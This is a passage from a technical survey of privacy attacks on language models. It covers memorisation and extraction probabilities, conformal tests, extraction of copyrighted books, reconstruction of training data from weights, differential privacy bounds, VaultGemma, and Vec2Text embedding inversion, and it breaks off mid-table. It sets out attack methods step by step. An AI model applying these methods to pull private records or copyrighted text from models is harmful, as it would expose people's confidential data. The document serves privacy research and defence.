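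Someone who has the passage and the weights can compute $p_z$ without generating any text. They run the prompt and target through the model together in a single pass, look up the probability the model assigns to each of the 50 target tokens given the text before it, and multiply these probabilities. Under top-40 sampling, they first discard all but the 40 most probable tokens at each position and rescale the rest to sum to one, so $p_z$ is exactly zero if any target token falls outside the top 40. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the model predicts each token from the true text rather than from its own earlier guesses.

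Measuring probability catches passages that greedy decoding misses. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked each of the first 36 tokens of a target as the most likely. It ranked the next one second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and did not return to the target. Yet the full target had a probability of 16.2 per cent under top-40 sampling, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average to generate it.

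### From probability to number of attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 10^{-3}$, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of success, and about 3,000 give 95 per cent. For $p = 10^{-21}$, even 100,000 attempts give a chance of only about one in $10^{16}$. Reaching 95 per cent takes $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. The probability per token need not be very low for this to happen. Over 50 tokens, $p = 10^{-3}$ corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.87 per token, and $p = 10^{-21}$ to 0.38.

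Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the observed success rates matched it. They then applied it to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, while an attacker with unlimited attempts would extract 9.04 per cent. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. Luo and colleagues use the same formula for diffusion models, but replace $p_z$ with their own product over filling steps.

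Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. For the smaller Pythia, an attacker using random sampling needs more than 17 attempts per passage to have an even chance of extracting each of as many passages as greedy decoding does. For a 99.9 per cent chance, the attacker needs more than 169. A service that allows only a few attempts would therefore leak less under random sampling than greedy tests suggest. The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of attempts.

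The formula gives the number of attempts needed for the text to appear, but an attacker must still recognise it. Hayes and colleagues note that phone and credit card numbers can be checked by outside means, so one success in a thousand attempts may be as harmful as a success on the first. A sentence from Maria Keller's note is harder to check. After a thousand attempts, an insurer would have a thousand plausible clinical sentences and no way to identify the real one unless the model kept repeating it.

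### How probable is too probable?

None of this settles whether a given probability is high enough to indicate memorisation. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron passages with 10,000 emails from a spam-research collection that the model had not seen. When they required a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 500,000 attempts, they could extract 4.4 per cent of the Enron passages and generate 0.3 per cent of the unseen emails. The gap is some evidence of memorisation, but the two collections contain different kinds of email, and the comparison gives no rule for judging a single passage.

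Cooper and colleagues supply one in *First Principles*, which they call a conformal test. It works as follows:

1. Collect $N$ matched controls for the candidates under test. A text with a near copy in the training data does not qualify.
2. Before looking at any scores, fix the model, the sampling method, the way of choosing prompts and the acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$. This is the chance of calling an unseen text memorised.
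3. Score the controls and the candidate in exactly the same way, for example by generation probability.
4. Compute the candidate's p-value from its rank among the controls:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}.$$

5. Claim memorisation if $\hat p \le \alpha$, and otherwise make no claim.

The last step applies a threshold. With 5,000 controls and $\alpha$ at 0.1 per cent, the candidate has to score higher than the fifth-highest control. If the candidate were another unseen text from the same source, it would be equally likely to land at any of the 5,001 ranks, so it would reach the top five at most 5 times in 5,001. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, but the number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000, the lowest false-positive rate it can certify is 1 in 5,001.

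The test also handles the "repeat after me" prompt without a special rule. Under that prompt, controls score as high as training texts, which raises the threshold so that almost no text exceeds it.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of controls, so the true false-positive rate for any one set may be higher or lower. In the example above, it would fall between about 0.03 and 0.2 per cent for 95 per cent of possible sets. The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. A hospital that tested 5,000 notes at 0.1 per cent should expect about five false alarms even if none of the notes had been in the training data.

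### Why short matches mislead

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which only continues text. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and matched them with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

With greedy decoding and a target of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The controls set a false-positive floor of 1.84 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, the model reproduced only 0.74 per cent of the training passages, but the floor fell to 0.04 per cent. Even that floor was too high, because it came from a single control that turned out to contain text from before the cut-off.

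Generation probabilities show the contrast between short and long targets more clearly. To hold false positives to about 0.1 per cent, a 10-token target must have a probability above 0.95, because the model predicts many unseen phrases of that length almost perfectly. For a 50-token target, $8.9 \times 10^{-6}$ is enough. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues could call 1.06 per cent of the short targets memorised and 2.64 per cent of the long ones. The model generates long passages less often, but they are much better evidence of memorisation, and greedy decoding would have missed most of those that pass the test.

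*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the recall of copyrighted books, uses detailed plot summaries as prompts and counts every matching run of five or more words as extracted. Cooper and colleagues object that a model could assemble many such runs from common phrases and the words in the summary, and that the study did not test the same kind of prompt on unseen books.

Controls that the model has already seen have the opposite effect. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text, and most of them scored among the highest. At the strictest setting, removing the twelve raised the memorised share from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent. A few bad controls can therefore hide most of the memorisation in a sample, but they cannot create false alarms.

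### Two hundred books

Average rates like these can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models for memorisation of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They chose half of the books at random and the rest by hand, including popular titles and works by authors suing Meta, so the sample does not represent the whole collection.

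They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, used the first half of each window as the prompt, and computed the probability that the model would produce the second half, the target. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. They counted a target as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, and defined a book's coverage as the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted target.

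Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6 per cent on random passages from Books3. Yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 per cent. For 43 per cent of that book, a single extraction attempt would succeed at least half the time. But no model had memorised more than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, at any reported threshold. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 per cent even in Llama 3.1 70B, though many exceeded 10 per cent.

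A book's popularity does not fully explain how much of it a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 49.1 per cent for *The Alchemist*, against 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Among models of similar size, newer versions of Llama usually memorised more than older ones. Developers' training choices evidently matter a great deal, but most developers do not publish enough about their data for the study to identify which ones.

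Two kinds of control support the results. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, a novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable of some 62,000 targets had a probability of about $10^{-16}$, thirteen orders of magnitude below the threshold.

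The sliding window measures memorisation, but it needs half of the book as prompts, so high coverage does not mean that someone without the book could extract it. The exception was *Harry Potter*, which Cooper and colleagues extracted from Llama 3.1 70B starting with the first few words of the first chapter. They had the model continue from its own output, and inserted a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly perfect copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step and involves no randomness, so anyone with the weights can repeat the result.

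### Counting near matches

Requiring every token to match still misses many near-verbatim copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B completes one passage exactly with a probability of 14.3 per cent. Its most probable continuation, at 14.8 per cent, differs from the book by one token, and a third version, at 6.7 per cent, differs by two. A reader would recognise all three as Fitzgerald's sentence, and their combined probability is 35.8 per cent.

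The near-verbatim extraction probability is the total over every continuation $v$ that is close enough to the target $s$:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v:\; d(v,s) \le \varepsilon} P_\phi(v \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Here $d$ is a distance such as the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. One pass through the model is no longer enough, because it scores only one continuation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{12}$ ways to replace up to two tokens in a target of 50. Random sampling also requires a lot of computation, since it takes about 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of 0.1 per cent reliably.

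The close variants of a memorised text tend to be among the model's most probable continuations, so a search over those continuations can estimate the variants' total probability. At each step, the algorithm extends each of its 20 partial continuations by its 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the final step, it checks all 800, discards those too far from the target, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The search may miss some variants but never counts one twice, so the sum is a lower bound on the true total. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

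On Wikipedia passages, counting near matches raised the extractable share for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. For some passages in the experiments, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 85 per cent. These passages would have counted as safe under an exact-match test, although a user who entered the prompt would usually receive almost the whole passage.

How much a near match reveals depends on the secret. Keller's note with a comma missing still gives away her illness, but her phone number with one wrong digit may be useless. The distance $\varepsilon$ therefore has to suit the kind of text.

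### Memorised, but out of reach

The threshold of 0.1 per cent in the 200-book study was deliberately high. To find out how much lower it could go, Cooper and colleagues compared four books from Books3 with newer books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They removed quotations of older text from the newer books, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining 50-token target in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten.

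| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
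| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | one target only | – |

These thresholds have no certified false-positive rate, because the windows overlap heavily and each control is a single book, which may be easier or harder to predict than its partner for reasons unrelated to training. The last column shows that most of the text above the threshold is far above it, so a moderately poor match between the books would not change the results much.

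Most of this text is too improbable to extract by sampling in practice. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractably memorised only if its score clears the threshold from matched controls and a fixed procedure can generate it with near certainty within a realistic query budget. In their example, a 95 per cent chance of success within 100,000 queries requires a probability of at least $3 \times 10^{-5}$ per query. By this standard, 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, and 18.7 per cent if up to five tokens may differ. More than half of the book is thus memorised but too unlikely to be generated within that budget.

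The computation needed for extraction depends on the attacker's method as well as the model. The beam search described above used about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per passage. It recovered near-verbatim versions of 17.1 per cent of the book, including 2.3 per cent of the book that random sampling would not reach within 100,000 attempts. However, the correct version was often one of 800 continuations, and taking only the most probable one recovered 13.6 per cent of the book.

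Text that is too improbable to extract by sampling is not necessarily private, because an attacker can still test guesses about it. Anyone with the weights can use a single pass to score a passage they suspect was in the training data, and a score of $10^{-15}$, well above a threshold of $10^{-21}$, would suggest that it was. An attacker can also look for a short secret in a known place. If they have most of Keller's note and want only the name of her drug, they can insert each candidate and compare the scores, as in the ranking of planted numbers by exposure.

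### Can models complete text they never saw?

Some researchers doubt that extraction shows much. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, took passages that a model had completed, removed them from its training data, and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed many of them. The researchers also built training sets that did not contain a target text, as judged by overlapping word sequences, but still taught the model to complete it.

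*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures models' capacity to memorise by training them on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model could predict about them had to be memorised. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on more real text than this capacity could hold, the models retained less about individual texts and relied more on general patterns. On this view, a model trained on a very large dataset may complete a passage because it has learned how such passages go.

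Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates of training text from the passages it treated as unseen. If developers delete one exact copy of a line of the US Constitution from the training data and the model still completes the line, it has probably memorised it from another copy with different punctuation. They add that a claim of memorisation always concerns a particular procedure and set of controls, so the failure of one procedure does not discredit the others.

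The reply is convincing about memorisation, and the retraining experiment supports it, since Liu and colleagues found that near-duplicates caused some of the completions that persisted. But their result is still a problem for anyone trying to prove that a particular document was in the training data. If Keller's doctor copied a paragraph from one note into another, a model trained only on the second note could complete the first. The model would have memorised the paragraph, and this would harm Keller just as much, but the hospital could truthfully say that it had never trained the model on the first note.

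The capacity estimate does not contradict the book results either. Morris and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If their figure also held for Llama 3.1 70B, that model could store about 250 billion bits. Spread evenly over the roughly 15 trillion tokens of its training data, this is less than 0.02 bits per token, far too little to store most of the data. But a novel of a million characters, compressed to two bits per character, needs only two million bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the total, so the model would have ample room for *Harry Potter*.

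### What the test cannot settle

A text that fails the conformal test may still be in the weights. The test bounds false positives but gives no estimate of false negatives, because a different prompt might raise the text's probability. In the 200-book study, Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

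Good controls do not always exist. Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another Sherlock Holmes story, so the ones he wrote have no matched control. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing the text with a broader class of unseen writing, such as other mysteries, and stating that the claim is relative to that class. This weakens the claim, because Doyle's prose might be easier to predict than a modern author's for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

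A test on clinical notes could err in the same direction. If a hospital changed its templates or began to prescribe new drugs after the cut-off, later notes would be harder to predict than earlier ones. The threshold would then be too low, and ordinary notes from before the change would look memorised. Copied passages in the later notes would raise the threshold, but the two errors might not cancel out.

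## Reconstructing a training record from the weights, and the limit set by differential privacy

An attacker who holds a model's weights can try to reconstruct training records from them without prompting the model, because training computed the weights from those records. Most experiments of this kind use small image classifiers, partly because it is easy to see whether a reconstructed picture resembles the original. The theory that developed from these experiments applies to any kind of record, including text, and gives developers a way to limit what any attacker can recover.

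### Solving for the training images

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, attacked networks that sort images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. Their method relies on gradients. The gradient of a network's output for an image is a list with one number per weight, which gives how much the output would change if that weight changed slightly. Earlier theoretical work had shown that if training continues long after a simple network classifies every training image correctly, the weights settle, up to scale, into a particular form:

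$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its class (1 or −1), $\Phi$ is the network's output, and each $\lambda_i$ is a coefficient of zero or more. So $\theta$ is a weighted sum of the gradients for the training images. An attacker knows $\theta$ and can compute the gradient for any image, so only the images and the coefficients are unknown.

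To find them, Haim and colleagues started with random noise in place of the images, computed how far the sum was from the real weights, and adjusted the pixels and coefficients step by step to reduce the difference. This can work when there are more equations than unknowns. Their classifier for animals and vehicles had about 4 million weights, each supplying one equation, while its 500 training images contained about 1.5 million unknown pixel values.

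They recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise, from this classifier and a similar one for handwritten digits. The method misses images that the network classifies by more than the minimum margin, because their coefficients in the sum are zero. It also worked less well as the training set grew. The researchers identified the successful reconstructions by comparing about 100,000 candidates with the real training images, which an attacker could not do.

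Later work has extended the method but not scaled it up much. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) applies it to networks with more than two classes and to other training objectives. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all attacks of this type were still limited to a few thousand training examples, and mostly to very simple networks. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) suggests why. In its experiments, reconstruction began to succeed only when the number of weights exceeded roughly the number of training examples times the number of values in each example.

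Large language models are far from that threshold. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight, so even if each token counted as a single unknown, the unknowns would far outnumber the equations. If the same rule holds for text, nobody could solve for the whole training set. Individual passages can still be recovered, as the near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter* shows.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset may be riskier, because there are fewer records to solve for. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reconstructs data from the change in the weights during training. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model and releases the result, anyone can compute that change by subtracting the public weights from the released ones. But the equations may have several solutions, as *Data Reconstruction* (2026) warns about the original method,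 so records that fit the weights may not be the real ones.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses an easier task for language models. It uses the weights before and after fine-tuning to select documents similar to the fine-tuning data from a large public collection. On a news classification task, training on the selected documents gave 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and a benchmark of 88 per cent. The selection gives a good idea of what kind of text the developer used, but it cannot reproduce a private note that is not in the public collection.

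### An attacker who knows every record but one

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study an informed attacker who has the weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and wants the missing record.

If the model is simple, such as logistic regression, this attacker can solve for the missing record exactly using only algebra. When training has finished, the gradients of the loss for all the records sum to zero, so the missing record's gradient must be minus the sum of the others. The attack works whether or not the model has overfitted.

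Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to do the calculation:

1. Collect thousands of images of the same general kind as the missing one.
2. For each of these images, train a separate model on the known records plus that image.
3. Train a "reconstructor" network that takes a model's weights as input and outputs the image that was added.
4. Give the reconstructor the weights of the real model.

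They tested the attack on 1,000 missing images of handwritten digits and 1,000 missing colour photographs. As a baseline, they used the most similar image the attacker already had. The average squared error per pixel was 0.0089 for digits, against 0.0232 for the baseline, and 0.0049 for photographs, against 0.0291. The attack still worked when the attacker knew 50,000 other photographs instead of 5,000, so a larger dataset protects a single record less than one might expect. It also worked when the attacker saw only the model's output scores and not its weights.

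However, the attack failed when the attacker did not know the random weights that training started from. The error for digits rose to three times the baseline, and training the reconstructor on 5 million models did not help. A hospital can keep its starting weights secret if it trains a model from scratch, but not if it fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can download those weights.

The cost of the attack is a more reliable obstacle, because few attackers could afford to train thousands of copies of a large language model. The attacked models had only about 8,000 and 55,000 weights, and the attacker had to train about 10,000 models to beat the baseline on photographs.

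### A ceiling on the attacker's success

A developer cannot test every possible attack. Balle and colleagues therefore define a property, reconstruction robustness, that covers all of them. Suppose the attacker knows the other records, $D_-$, and has a prior $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each value the missing record $Z$ might have. A training procedure $M$ is $(\eta, \gamma)$-reconstruction robust if, for any $D_-$ and any method $R$ of guessing the record from the model,

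$$P\big[\ell(Z, R(M(D_- \cup \{Z\}))) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma.$$

The function $\ell$ measures the error of the guess. The probability that the attacker's guess has an error of $\eta$ or less is at most $\gamma$.

The value of $\gamma$ means little without the probability that an attacker who ignores the model succeeds with the single best guess from prior knowledge. Balle and colleagues call this probability $\kappa$. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the example of a photograph of a car whose licence plate has four digits. The attacker may want only the digits, and if all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, $\kappa$ is $10^{-4}$.

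Differential privacy limits how far $\gamma$ can exceed $\kappa$. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failures, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records. The training procedure has to be random because, if it always produced the same weights from the same data, an attacker who knew all the other records could train once with a suspected record and once without it, and see which result matched the released weights.

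The ceiling follows in three steps. Take $\delta = 0$ and any guessing method. For a given record, let $S$ be the set of models from which the method guesses that record successfully. By the definition, training on the record makes a model in $S$ at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as training without it. But a model trained without the record contains no information about it, so an attacker who guesses from that model succeeds with a probability of at most $\kappa$, averaged over the possible records. Hence

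$$\gamma \le \kappa e^{\varepsilon}.$$

For the four-digit plate, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 keeps the attacker's chance below about 0.07 per cent, which is seven times the chance of a blind guess. The limit rises to 30 per cent at an $\varepsilon$ of 8, and above about 9.2 there is no limit.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when a record is repeated. If the data contain four copies, removing the record takes four steps, each of which can change the probability by up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. At an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the combined factor is up to $e^{8}$, which raises the ceiling from 0.07 to 30 per cent. This matters for clinical notes, which doctors often copy, and it agrees with the strong effect of repetition on extraction.

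Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) extend the result to language models in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. Their attacker can send any number of prompts but may submit at most $m$ guesses, so $\kappa$ becomes the chance that the best list of guesses made without the model contains the secret. With $\delta$ included, the attacker's chance of success is at most $\delta + \kappa e^{\varepsilon}$. For 1,000 guesses at a random nine-digit number, $\kappa$ is one in a million. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 and $\delta$ is negligible, the limit is 0.3 per cent for a number that occurs four times in the training data and 2.2 per cent for one that occurs five times.

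Che and colleagues also prove that no lower ceiling holds in general for small $\kappa$, because some procedures with the same $\varepsilon$ let an attacker reach this one. The guarantee is therefore only useful for secrets that are hard to guess. Anyone who knows Maria Keller's medication could guess her diagnosis nine times in ten, so $\kappa$ is already 0.9, and no value of $\varepsilon$ will lower it.

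Another weakness is that $\kappa$ depends on the easiest record to guess. Suppose half of a clinic's notes consist of the same standard sentence. A blind guess at a note is then right half the time, and even at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 the ceiling is too high to rule out reconstruction of Keller's unusual note. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes computing the prior chance for the attacker's particular guess.

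### Training with noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a modified form of the standard training algorithm. At each step, the software selects each training example with a small probability $q$ and computes the gradient for each one selected. It clips, or shrinks, any gradient longer than a limit $C$, so that no example can move the weights very far. It then sums the resulting gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and uses the result to update the weights. The noise hides whether any one example was used. The privacy guarantee covers anything anyone does with the weights after training.

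The value of $\varepsilon$ rises with $q$ and the number of steps, and falls as the noise increases. But $\varepsilon$ alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. The ceiling $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ has to hold for every procedure with the same $\varepsilon$, and DP-SGD may be safer than the worst of them. Hayes and colleagues calculate a tighter limit directly from the noise. They simulate what the noisy gradients would look like without the record, and find the fraction $\kappa$ of outcomes that would most strongly suggest its presence. The limit is the probability of those outcomes when the record is present.

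They also built an attack to see how close an attacker can get. It assumes the attacker sees every noisy gradient during training and has a shortlist of candidates for the missing record. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradients it would have produced and measures how well they line up with the noisy ones, then picks the best match.

With a shortlist of 10 images and an $\varepsilon$ of 4, the simple formula gives a ceiling above 100 per cent, so it sets no limit. When each training step used about 1 per cent of the data, the tighter limit was about 20 per cent and the attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. When each step used nearly all the data, with more noise to keep $\varepsilon$ at 4, the limit was 35 per cent and the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time. The attack comes close to the limit in both cases, so there is little room for a better one. Two models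 with the same guarantee can therefore differ substantially in risk, and a developer who reports only $\varepsilon$ leaves out information that matters.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) takes a similar approach but sets a minimum for the size of the error. It uses the noise and sampling settings of every training run, together with an estimate of how varied the data are, to compute the smallest error an attacker can expect. A developer can also choose that minimum error first and calculate the noise required.

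### Language models trained with differential privacy

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. At the time it was the largest open model trained this way. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google's software packed short documents together and split long ones, so a patient's record could span several sequences. The software also counted repeated sequences separately, although the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. A four-digit secret that occurs in one sequence has the 0.07 per cent ceiling calculated above. For one that occurs in seven, the effective $\varepsilon$ is 14 and the guarantee provides no protection.

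VaultGemma performed much worse than Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size. It scored 11.2 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 51.8 compared with 71.3. The noise may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. Training also took a lot of computation, with an average of about 518,000 sequences in each step, because larger batches reduce the effect of the noise.

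Google ran the prefix-completion test on about a million training passages and found no memorisation in VaultGemma, even when it counted completions that differed from the target by up to 10 per cent. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised a measurable amount. The test can miss weakly memorised text, but the differential privacy guarantee for text that occurs in only one sequence holds regardless of the test result.

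Most organisations will fine-tune an existing model instead of training their own. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents the software Google used for VaultGemma as a tool for fine-tuning on confidential data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how well such protection works. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, each between one and 50 times, and prompted the models with the text that came before each secret. Training each model three times gave 2,400 attempts per method. The table also gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

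| Model | Extracted, ordinary training | Extracted, clipping only | Extracted, DP-SGD ($\varepsilon = 5$) | MNLI accuracy, ordinary training | MNLI accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 831 | 364 | 0 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 175 | 218 | 0 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 129 | 109 | 0 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, and it raised MNLI scores for three of the four models, but it did not reliably prevent extraction. For Gemma 3, it increased the number of secrets extracted. With both clipping and noise, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing, even at an $\varepsilon$ of 8 and when they drew ten random samples per secret. The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. Gemma 2 remained useful, while VaultGemma did no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

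VaultGemma also leaked when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without noise, revealing 46 per cent of the secrets that occurred 50 times. Private pretraining does not protect data that a developer adds later. The VaultGemma report points out that if a hospital adds noise only during fine-tuning, the model can still reveal whatever it had memorised before.

The results for secrets repeated 50 times are much better than the theory guarantees, because at an $\varepsilon$ of 5 it gives no meaningful bound for 50 copies. Ten samples per secret would usually miss a secret that the model outputs once in a thousand attempts. But a membership test did no better than chance on the models trained with noise, which suggests that they had retained little about the planted secrets. A hospital could reasonably take this as evidence that the protection works against ordinary attackers, but could not promise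 patients that it would work against all attackers.

### Worst-case attackers and real ones

An attacker is unlikely to know every patient's record except Keller's. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024) also objects that an attacker whose shortlist contains the target record already has that record, so the attack is pointless. If developers plan only for such attackers, they will add more noise and lose more accuracy than they need to. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, whereas users of a deployed model usually see only its outputs.

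The point about shortlists is stronger for photographs than for short secrets. Anyone can list all 10,000 four-digit PINs, but learning which one is Keller's would be a serious breach. Balle and colleagues concede that their attacker is unrealistic, but give two main reasons for assuming it. A defence that stops the strongest attacker also stops every weaker one, and the definition of differential privacy already implies an attacker who knows every other record. They also note that developers often publish weights, and that determined attackers can extract them from products.

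How realistic the worst case is depends on what is released. VaultGemma's weights are public, so its developers had to assume that attackers would have them. Attackers can see every gradient during training much less often, mainly in federated learning, where several parties train a model together and exchange updates. Hayes and colleagues report that the attack on the final weights failed at any reasonable privacy setting, while their first attack on the gradients, which did not use a shortlist, began to reconstruct digits well at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000. *From Mean to Extreme* recommends that developers report both a worst-case limit and a limit for a more practical attacker, but notes that the second may be too optimistic.

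The right value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on what the developer needs to hide. Hayes and colleagues point out that membership of a social network is usually public, while the photographs people share there are private. A developer who wants to protect only the photographs can use a larger $\varepsilon$ and keep more accuracy, because reconstructing a photograph takes far more information than inferring membership. A hospital that trains a model only on psychiatric patients cannot do this, since membership alone would reveal that a person was one of them.

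Even a small $\varepsilon$ protects only the records used in training. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD and then gave it 1,500 new texts. At an $\varepsilon$ of 2, 4 or 8, the hidden states still identified the right text every time.

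## Recovering the input text from hidden states and embeddings

A search index or a remote server may hold vectors computed from submitted text instead of the text itself. An attacker who obtains the vectors can often recover the wording, and how easily depends largely on whether there is one vector for the whole text or one for every token.

### From one embedding to a sentence

Early attacks on embeddings recovered only fragments, such as some of a text's keywords or its words in no particular order, according to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026). Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, set out to recover whole sentences. Their method, Vec2Text, exploits the fact that an attacker can embed any guess and see how close it comes to the stolen vector. The attacker first trains two small language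 models on millions of texts and their embeddings, and then proceeds as follows:

1. The first model, the inverter, converts the stolen embedding into a draft text.
2. The attacker runs the draft through the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives the draft, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. It writes a new draft.
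4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the draft's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one.

For the line about Maria Keller, the first draft might be "Maria Keller drives a bus and takes lithium". Its embedding would be close to the stolen one, and the corrector would use the remaining difference to add her age or change the word order.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that Vec2Text, in its strongest setting, recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. They trained the same attack on two newer commercial embedding models and on GTR-base, an older open model that Morris and colleagues had also attacked. Each test text was 60 to 80 characters long, slightly longer than the line about Keller. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

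| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
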